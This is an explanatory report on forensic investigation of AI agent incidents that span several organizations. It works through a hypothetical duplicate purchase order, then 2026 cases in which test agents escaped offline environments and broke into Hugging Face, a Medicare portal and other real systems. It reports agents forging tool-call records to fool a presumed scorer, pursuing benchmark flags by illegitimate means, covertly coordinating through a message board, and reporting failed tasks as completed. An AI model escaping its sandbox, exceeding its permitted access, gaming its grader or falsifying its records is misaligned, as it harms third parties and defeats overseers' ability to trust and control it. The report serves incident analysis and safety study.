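# Investigating incidents that arise from interacting agents and tools of different organizations

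## How one failure leaves records in several organizations

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Many of these steps involve companies other than the one running the agent. One may host the model, another may supply data, and a third may sell the agent goods through an agent of its own. If these steps lead to a loss, the evidence is spread across the records of all these companies, and investigators have to obtain those records and piece them together.

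Few companies have connected their agents in this way so far. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail. They found that in mid-2026, outside software development, companies rarely set up several agents to work together, even within a single company. Their closest example to the case below is Pactum's software, whose agents negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf. The suppliers' negotiators are still people, though Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

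### An order placed twice

Suppose firm A runs a purchasing agent. A is the *deployer*, the organization that runs an agent for its own purposes or its customers'. Another company, the *developer*, trained the model inside the agent. A reaches that model through R, a *model router*, a service that forwards each request to one of several models or hosting companies. The agent gets stock levels from T, a *tool provider*, an organization that runs a service that agents call. Supplier S has a sales agent that takes orders.

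At ten one morning, A's agent asks T how many units of a certain part remain in A's warehouse. T answers 40, but the true figure is 540 because a delivery of 500 arrived at eight and T copies the warehouse data only at midnight. A reorders when stock falls below 100, so its agent sends S an order for 500 units. S's agent accepts the order, but the confirmation takes longer than the thirty seconds A's software allows, so A's agent gets a timeout error and sends the order again. S's agent treats the second message as a new order and confirms it too, so A has now bought 1,000 units it did not need.

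Retrying isn't necessarily careless, because after a timeout A's agent can't know whether the order went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes three states behind the same error: the seller never executed the request, the seller executed it but the reply got lost, or the request is still on its way. Checking before resending helps only in part. Suppose A's agent could look at a list of S's orders and resent only if the order was missing. If S is still processing the order and will book it δ seconds after the timeout, the order is missing from the list until then, just as if it had never arrived. To guarantee that a lost order is replaced within some time T₀, the agent must resend within T₀. It can't tell whether a missing order is lost or merely slow, so it resends in both cases, and it buys twice whenever δ exceeds T₀ plus the list's update delay.

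An *idempotency key* would remove the dilemma. The buyer attaches this label to an order so that the seller executes the order only once, even if it arrives several times. S's order interface has no field for such a key.

Li measured how often agents duplicate a write after a fault, using 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes where checking the records could settle what had happened, but in 56% of episodes where the first request was still under way. Offering a key on every write reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Because Li injected the faults, these rates describe what agents do once a fault occurs, not how often faults occur in business. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, which matters more to an investigator than the duplicate rates.

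### Four records, each in order

A *log* is a list of events that one system recorded. Each of the four companies has one, and an auditor who read only one of them would probably find nothing wrong.

| | On record | Missing | Why it looks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The stock figure of 40, an order, a timeout, a second order, one confirmation, a closing report of success | The age of the stock figure; what S did with the first order | The agent followed the reorder rule and tried again after an error |
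| R | A series of model requests from A's account, with times and the host that served each; the text too, if R keeps it | Whether the actions the model proposed took place | Every request got a valid response |
| T | One query with A's access key and the answer 40 | The delivery at eight; what A did with the number | The answer matched T's database, and T advertises a nightly update |
| S | Two orders for 500 units with different message numbers, and two confirmations | A's timeout; the fact that both messages served one purchase | Both orders were complete and came from a known customer |

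A's record is more than a log of this kind because it includes a *transcript*, which contains the inputs, outputs and tool calls of one agent run and, where A keeps it, the model's written reasoning. S may also have transcripts, possibly two. If S's software starts a new *agent instance* (a running copy of the agent with its own task, memory and permissions) for each incoming message, no single instance at S received both orders.

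Nobody has a *trace*, the linked record of all the operations across systems that served one request. A trace consists of *spans*, each of which is one timed operation with a pointer to the operation that caused it. A's first call to S is a span that begins when A sends the order, ends thirty seconds later in an error, and points to the model call that proposed the order. S's processing of that order is another span, which should point to A's call. It can do so only if A sent the necessary identifiers (called trace context) with the order and S stored them. If the spans were linked, anyone could see that two orders at S came from a single purchase at A. Without that link, no pointer connects one company's spans to the other's. Reid and colleagues call the result a "broken attribution chain".

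The double order is an *interaction failure*, meaning harm that results from how components affect one another, though each may have worked as designed. A's second message meant "the same order again", but S's agent read it as "another order". Reid and colleagues describe such misreadings between organizations as silent, since each agent acts on its own interpretation and no error appears anywhere. A retry without a key is poor engineering, and so is an order interface without one, but neither company's software departed from its specification. A search for a malfunctioning component would therefore find none.

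### What happened, who acted, what caused it

An investigator faces three questions here which are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

To establish what happened, the investigator has to compare A's record with S's, and T's with the warehouse's. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agent incidents, points out that delays, disagreeing clocks and inconsistent data across instances make this harder. It also raises the possibility that there is no single truth of what happened. In the example, that applies only to whether A placed one order or two. The records can't settle this because the answer depends on what counts as an order, but they can show that A's agent sent two messages for one purchase and that S's agent booked both.

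S's log contains an access key that belongs to A, but a dozen agents may use that key, so it may not identify which one acted. Reid and colleagues list three reasons why even a single company may be unable to trace an agent to a responsible person: several agents or people share a credential, one agent serves several people and the log omits whom it was serving at the time, or the company never linked its agents to anyone. The usual remedy is agent identifiers, which are labels that link an action to an agent or to the party responsible for it.

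The question of cause is about what would have happened otherwise, and no log contains that. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed architecture for collecting evidence on agents, put the question as a difference of probabilities. Let φ be the harm, here that S books two orders for one purchase. Investigators replay the recorded run with and without agent X, and the effect of X is

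v(X) = P(φ) − P(φ | X removed).

If the replay always ends in two orders, then removing A's agent takes the probability from 1 to 0, and removing S's agent does the same. Each has an effect of 1, and so does removing both. Sardianos and colleagues then compare the joint effect with the sum of the single ones:

ρ = (v(both) − v(A's agent) − v(S's agent)) / v(both) = (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1.

A value near 1 would mean that no agent made the difference alone, while a value of zero or less means that each agent could have averted the harm on its own. The calculation therefore confirms that both agents were causes, but it gives no reason to blame one over the other. It also doesn't capture the distinctive feature of this case, which is that the two agents interpreted the same message differently.

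It is a large assumption that investigators can replay the failure. A replay needs the same model version and the recorded responses of every outside service, and even then the model may act differently on the same input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier forensic work on an autonomous agent, which found that this nondeterminism fundamentally limits reconstruction. Sardianos and colleagues propose repeating the replay many times and reporting an interval.

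They also separate all of this from the question of who is accountable, which has its own standard of proof. Whether A must pay for the second 500 units depends on its contract with S, and a finding about causes may not settle that question.

### Where to look for causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives investigators three kinds of factor to consider when looking for the causes of an incident. Its framework is modeled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace causes from an organization's practices down to an individual's slip. *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code between the model and its tools). *Contextual factors* are the task,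 tools and information available in a particular situation. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. These errors are the most direct cause of the harm, and they result from system and contextual factors.

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of factor to the information that can test it. They sort this information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Applied to the double order, the framework looks like this:

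| Factor | In the example | Evidence that tests it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: training and learning methods | A tendency to repeat a failed step | System documentation, change logs, access to the same model version | The developer |
| System: prompt and scaffolding | The thirty-second limit; a fresh message number on every resend | Activity logs: system prompt, scaffolding logs. Documentation: change logs | A |
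| Contextual: task | A reorder rule with no word about timeouts | Activity logs: the user's instructions | A |
| Contextual: tools and information | T's ten-hour-old count; S's slow reply and missing key field | Activity logs: what the tools returned. Tool information: version, instructions, errors, state before and after the call | T and S; A has only what came back |
| Cognitive | A's agent treated a timeout as a failed order; S's agent treated a repeat as a new order | Activity logs: reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps | A for its agent, S for the other |

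A controls its prompt, its scaffolding and its reorder rule, and it could have told the agent to call a person after a timeout. It doesn't control the model's training, the age of T's data, the speed and design of S's order interface, or anything about S's agent. It also doesn't control which host R chooses, except where R lets its customers specify one. A also lacks evidence about most of these. For example, it could guess that S's agent started afresh with each message, but only S could confirm it.

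The framework is an awkward fit for S's agent. An analysis from A's side has to classify the agent under tools or information, like a database that responded late. But the agent has its own prompt, context and cognitive errors, so the analysis has to start over from S's side, using S's records.

Tool information deserves its own heading because small details of a tool can strongly affect what an agent does. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid idempotency key after a timeout and changed only the description of an additional key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the description read "Candidate recovery key" and in 39 of 40 when it read "Alternative key string". Two sibling models reused the valid key every time, and the tasks were synthetic, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. Still, if S had offered keys and described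 them badly, wording that S had since rewritten might have caused a double order. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident.

Their other main demand is that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default and keep them longer when an investigation needs them. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered agreements to store nothing for approved customers. If A notices the second order only when the invoice falls due after sixty days, part of the record may already be gone.

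The framework can fail for lack of data even in a case confined to one company's product. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make it hand over confidential data without any action by the user. Outside researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's own or had recognized them as foreign and complied anyway. To determine this, they would have needed the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which Microsoft had not published.

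### The state of incident analysis

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), a survey, describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent" and finds little agreement on what companies should monitor or report. According to the survey, no single actor can see all the signals of harm when they are spread across cloud providers, partner firms and downstream applications. The survey reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI companies and found that two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, explicitly commit to some form of downstream attribution. NVIDIA's commitment is to watermark what its models generate, which would not help trace a purchase order.

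Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies record inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration, keep a dated history of changes, and store all of this so that later tampering can be detected. A, R, T and S could each follow all of these guidelines and still be unable to link their records, because the guidelines do not require identifiers that pass from one company to the next.

Reporting rules are mostly written for incidents involving one system. The European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", whereas the OECD's framework includes a question about whether several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question how a report should capture each system's contribution. Their draft form lets the reporter fill in a separate system section for each system known to have played a part. A could complete that section for its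 own agent but would have to leave most of it blank for S's agent. A would probably have no duty to report, since the EU's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for outcomes such as death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. S would have two regular orders on its books and no reason to think that anything had gone wrong.

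## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: one incident, several partial records

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew more than the supplier in the double-order example. In mid-July 2026 it knew that an intruder had spent a weekend inside its production systems, but not who the intruder was. OpenAI, whose agents had broken in, didn't know either. The two companies took about a week to find out that they were looking at the same event, and the published accounts still differ on how many agents took part and what the agents' goal was.

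### The parties and their records

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, an unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, did the rest. On July 8, agents began reaching the internet from a test environment meant to keep them offline. They then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base to attack Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

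| Party | Part in the event | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the agents and the internal servers they misused | The agents' transcripts and the messages they left for one another |
| JFrog | Makes Artifactory, the software store on those servers | The flaws, once OpenAI reported them; OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog probably had no record of the agents' activity |
| A customer of Modal | Ran the program that became the agents' base (the "sandbox" below) | Commands that agents ran there |
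| "Organization 1", a platform that OpenAI doesn't name | Hosted a user's account in which agents stored files | The stored files |
| Hugging Face | The target | The effects on its own servers |

OpenAI had by far the most evidence, some of it early. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic in the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator rights on it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, reported the flaw to JFrog the next day and let the tests resume on July 7. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*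 (2026) treats these missed signals as the main news in the report.

### A notice without a culprit

On July 16 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion. The company had already worked out that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. The two possibilities it considered were a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that had no restrictions. Both would have meant that an outsider was misusing an AI model. In fact, the developer itself was running the model in a test, with safeguards reduced on purpose, which Hugging Face had not considered. The company could hardly have guessed this from its logs, because a command that arrives at a server doesn't identify the model that wrote it.

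Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, which were Anthropic's according to Fortune (2026). The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials within the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

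Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident happens. The outside researchers who later examined OpenAI's records ran into the same filters, but OpenAI could switch the filters off for them. A victim would need to have arranged this with a provider in advance.

### How two investigations became one

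On July 17, after learning of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders came across the account at Organization 1, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files stored there. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

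In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI's report makes a slightly weaker claim, that the credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating one incident. Agents had also used Hugging Face credentials that anyone could find online, so matching credentials did not have to mean a single intruder. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1, which made coincidence very unlikely.

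The credential, server name and account name ended up in both companies' records as by-products of the attack. Unlike trace context, they weren't meant to link records, and they became useful only once the two companies talked. OpenAI doesn't say in its report when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or whether an outsider could have recognized it as OpenAI's. If an outsider could have, the answer to the question left open in the July 16 notice may have been in Hugging Face's own records before OpenAI called.

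OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on July 21. It also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done in both networks.

### Rebuilding the attack from someone else's machine

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, according to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. According to OpenAI, an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on July 11, so more than half of this period came before Hugging Face's own logs could have shown much.

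The missing part came from the agents' logs in the sandbox at Modal, some of which Hugging Face retrieved while fighting off the intrusion. It mapped the entries to the commands the agents had issued, then looked for their effects in its own logs, mainly those of the servers that process datasets. The agents had split and encrypted many of their payloads, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them. Where the two sets of logs matched, investigators had both the command and its result. Spans linked by trace context would have connected commands to their results without this reconstruction.

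OpenAI's chronology provides a small independent check on Hugging Face's record, and the two fit. At 03:32 on July 9, about an hour after the earliest action that Hugging Face recovered, an agent told other agents how to use the sandbox. But Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs, and the agents also sent requests through other public web services, so the 17,600 recovered actions don't measure the full size of the attack.

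### What outsiders found in public

HiddenLayer (2026), a security company not involved in the incident, collected its own evidence. The agents had used public repositories on Hugging Face as drop points, where they left commands, tools and stolen data for later collection. HiddenLayer's monitoring detected two of these repositories during the attack and automatically listed their contents. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a reprint of the company's report, says this turned up 544 objects, of which HiddenLayer retrieved 510. They include the source code of dozens of tools, the output of commands and files taken from Hugging Face, mostly intact.

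The uploads cover eight hours and 36 minutes from the evening of July 11, or 8% of a campaign of about 108 hours. But that period includes the phase in which the agents extended their access, and for parts of it HiddenLayer could follow individual commands. OpenAI later arranged to preserve and remove the files at Organization 1, and it describes one of the datasets that carried commands to Hugging Face's servers as "then-public", so anyone who started looking in August would have found less.

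Recovered files of this kind are direct evidence of what the agents wrote, but weak evidence of what they achieved. On OpenAI's side, for example, agents planted a doctored software image in Artifactory under a trusted name. OpenAI confirmed that the image was in place but found no sign that any workload loaded it. At Hugging Face, agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the proposal was closed before any of it entered a release. Someone who had only the code would probably have taken both for successful attacks on a software supply chain. A command's output is better evidence of its effect than the command itself, and the log of the machine that was supposed to run it is better still.

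### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI also let in researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The researchers worked mainly with two records. One was a copy of the "message board", an area of Artifactory where agents had left each other notes by writing them as folder names. It contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning.

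For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way are good for confirming an existing account but poor for finding what it leaves out. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit that mentioned the board in any way, some of them from the earlier set. Outsiders can easily misread such material. The researchers had thought that PHASEONE, a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

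To measure how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues checked them against the board. They drew 100 messages at random from the week of July 7 to 13 and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If they couldn't find it, either the agent or part of its transcript was missing from the collection. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it, because most had small gaps. Some gaps arose when the test environment reset an agent's workspace, and some transcripts ended early.

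The method is sound and could be used in other cases where two systems recorded the same acts, but the sample was small. If the researchers had found 91 of 100 messages, the true share could lie anywhere between about 84% and 95%. A test that starts from the board also can't detect communication that never reached it, and agents passed files to one another through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets as well. Based on scans of the transcripts they had, Wijk and colleagues believe that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

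#### False entries

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of tool calls, which can be harder to notice than gaps. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST because a different command had run in its place. The agents were testing ways to fake a proper solution because they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. OpenAI had not set up such a check. All the false entries that the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognize, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. But the researchers' search missed some cases, and they could not exclude subtler ones.

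These transcripts recorded what the tool system returned, but agents had taken over part of that system. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that AI companies use storage that reveals later changes, but it would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when they were recorded. To expose a false entry, an investigator needs a record that the agent couldn't reach, such as the log of the server that received the real command.

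OpenAI's account seems to differ from that of Wijk and colleagues, who say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts the researchers were given. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent managed to change a log after the fact, and the researchers also found no case where one did. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so neither report addresses the discrepancy.

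The copy of the message board may be incomplete or altered. OpenAI made it on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. The researchers saw attempts to do so but no successes, though they had no transcripts from July 19.

#### Analysis by the same kind of model

Nobody could read this much text in six days, so the researchers handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages, but they were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarized how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a code change under a harmless-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.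 When the researchers had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary may have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues say that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific instance of it lying to them, but could not rule it out. They checked what they could by hand, and say they are less sure about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine directly. The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, so the researchers had to estimate the times.

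Using a different model for the analysis would have removed one obvious conflict of interest, though not the risk of ordinary mistakes. Hugging Face's reconstruction relied on GLM-5.2, so it avoided this conflict.

#### The terms of access

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. The official period began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, so the description is fair in practice. The inquiry did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how it investigated the incident. It also left out three topics from METR's own outline for such inquiries, including how the behavior arose in training. The inquiry therefore provided no independent examination of the warning signs that OpenAI missed in June and early July.

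OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in a private version, and cut some details of the research model's training. The researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they mark it. They were not paid, though the computing credits were free.

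They defend these terms with unusual frankness, acknowledging that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they argue that OpenAI's openness to questions and further data requests sets a strong precedent. The record partly supports this, since OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more material each time they showed that something was missing. Their concern about discouraging companies is still a reason to be more cautious about drawing conclusions from what the report omits than from what it states.

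OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so neither the visitors nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out the kind of replay that Sardianos and colleagues propose for finding causes.

### One agent or about 700

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" throughout its summary, as does HiddenLayer's report. Wijk and colleagues, however, found roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

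Hugging Face had seen some signs that more than one agent was involved. Its first notice mentions a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but this doesn't establish how many agents there were, since one agent can use many machines and many agents can share one. The names the agents used to tell themselves apart were on the board, inside OpenAI. From the outside, the commands looked like the work of one attacker because they arrived through one base and used shared tools and credentials. Correcting that impression required the board and the transcripts.

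Even so, the number depends on what counts as taking part, and many of the 700 may have contributed little. The figure also rests largely on the unreliable analysis agents, and OpenAI gives no total. The board shows that an agent called 38148c posted working credentials on July 10 and found a first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers early the next morning. Others repeated the method, and that afternoon an agent called JAN183411 was the first to run commands on the servers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to "an instance" of the research model, which is hard to reconcile with two agents making the two main breakthroughs, unless OpenAI was using the phrase loosely.

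Identifying the cause depends on whether one agent or many carried out the intrusion. If one agent did everything, removing it would have prevented the harm. But if hundreds were sharing methods and repeating one another's steps, removing any one of them might have changed nothing, because another could have taken its place. The measure that Sardianos and colleagues propose would then give each agent an effect near zero, although together they caused all of the harm. In that case, an investigator would do better to examine the board they had in common.

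### Stealing solutions or studying the scorer

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. This was a reasonable conclusion because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. OpenAI takes the same view in its report.

Wijk and colleagues disagree. In their view, the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how its scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a successful break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how these flags were generated and could produce one for any task. Many were already convinced that their task could not be solved in the permitted way. But the agents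 held back because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

The five datasets don't show which explanation is right, because an agent with either aim would have opened them. The agents' written reasoning can show this at least in part, but Hugging Face didn't have it. OpenAI and the researchers did, and they reached different conclusions. According to OpenAI's report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the benchmark, that no model had ever solved. This fits the researchers' explanation rather better than OpenAI's, because a truly impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. But some of the 198 may merely be hard, and written reasoning is not a perfect guide to what drives a model. Wijk and colleagues say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer.

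## Agent intrusions discovered weeks or months later

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it three days after the attack ended. In several other 2026 cases, the owners of the affected systems either noticed nothing or mistook what they saw for spam. Much of the evidence was in stored transcripts that nobody had yet searched for intrusions.

| Episode | Agents active | Discovered | Affected party told | Made public |
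|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in a test environment of the contractor Irregular | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Meta's model in a test by Irregular | Not stated | By Irregular, date not stated | Not stated | August 5 |
| OpenAI's agent on an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | May 24 to July 2 | By OpenAI some weeks before September 4; by outside researchers in late August | A moderator saw spam on June 2 | September 4 |
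| Agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | Before August 4 | August 4 |

The Hugging Face attack led to three of these discoveries. It prompted Anthropic to search its own tests and the researchers who found the wiki to start looking for stray agents, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in the review that followed the attack. The two companies' searches were possible only because they had kept the transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after thirty days, as it did by default with customers' inputs and outputs in 2025, the transcript of an April run would have been gone by late July.

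### Tests in a contractor's environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three incidents involved the environment of Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew of the open connection until the review in July. Responsibility for the setup was therefore divided, since Irregular provided the environment and Anthropic provided the prompt.

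Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four of these, all by Claude Opus 4.7, affected the same company. The transcripts include the model's written reasoning, which no victim's log could show. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and it carried on.

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's post also says that "the affected organizations" had not detected the activity, but Anthropic was still trying to contact the third, so it could know this for only two.

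An outside organization did detect part of one incident. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. PyPI apparently hadn't learned where the package came from, because Anthropic later had to give PyPI's team the relevant indicators. Anthropic counts the security company among the three affected organizations and doesn't say who owned the other 14 systems.

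Meta learned of the incident from the contractor, Irregular, according to the statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Meta confirmed the incident on August 5, according to a CNN report that Willison (2026) quotes, and said that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Mann, who broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta doesn't say in its quoted remarks whether that company had noticed.

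CTV News reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration" by Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding and listed checks that both sides had neglected. Both accounts come from Irregular's customers. To decide between them, an investigator would need the agreed specification of the environment and a dated history of its settings. Ezell and colleagues call for this kind of system documentation.

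OpenAI also named Irregular in an August 4 update about a test that should have been offline. According to OODA Loop's *Meta AI Model Hacked Outside Company, Adding to Concerns Over Rogue Bots*, the benchmark in Meta's case was also behind some of the earlier incidents. Each developer could search only its own runs, so Irregular was best placed to see that the incidents had a common source. Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27. Irregular may then have found Meta's case by checking its other customers' tests, but Meta didn't say what prompted the notice.

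### Eighty-three days to a shared inbox

The delay in discovering the Medicare intrusion is the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

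OpenAI's email arrived on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion by the Australian calendar. The company had documented the intrusion internally by August 12, so it took at most 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to report it. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on September 19.

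OpenAI and Services Australia both had records of the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had no reason to examine the relevant entries in its logs until the email, after which it searched them to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

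The agency's early account also relied on OpenAI's. A briefing for the minister on September 18 reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept ongoing access. OpenAI's email had made the same points in nearly the same words, and the agency's team was still reviewing its logs that day. The briefing went a little further than the email by also reporting no evidence that anyone had accessed or altered "data", although OpenAI had written that the model read internal program files and created a test file on the server. Readers could easily have mistaken the briefing for independent confirmation of OpenAI's findings.

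Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That reason has some merit, because an early notice may be wrong about what an agent did. But some of the missing facts were in Services Australia's logs, which OpenAI could not get without telling the agency. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform others "even with partial information". The agency wasn't pressing for quick public disclosure. Its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

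Searching old records is slow and expensive. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. It covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents. Monitoring during a run is much faster. Kwon said that alarms during training had since allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government websites and found none. Outsiders can't check this result without access to the transcripts.

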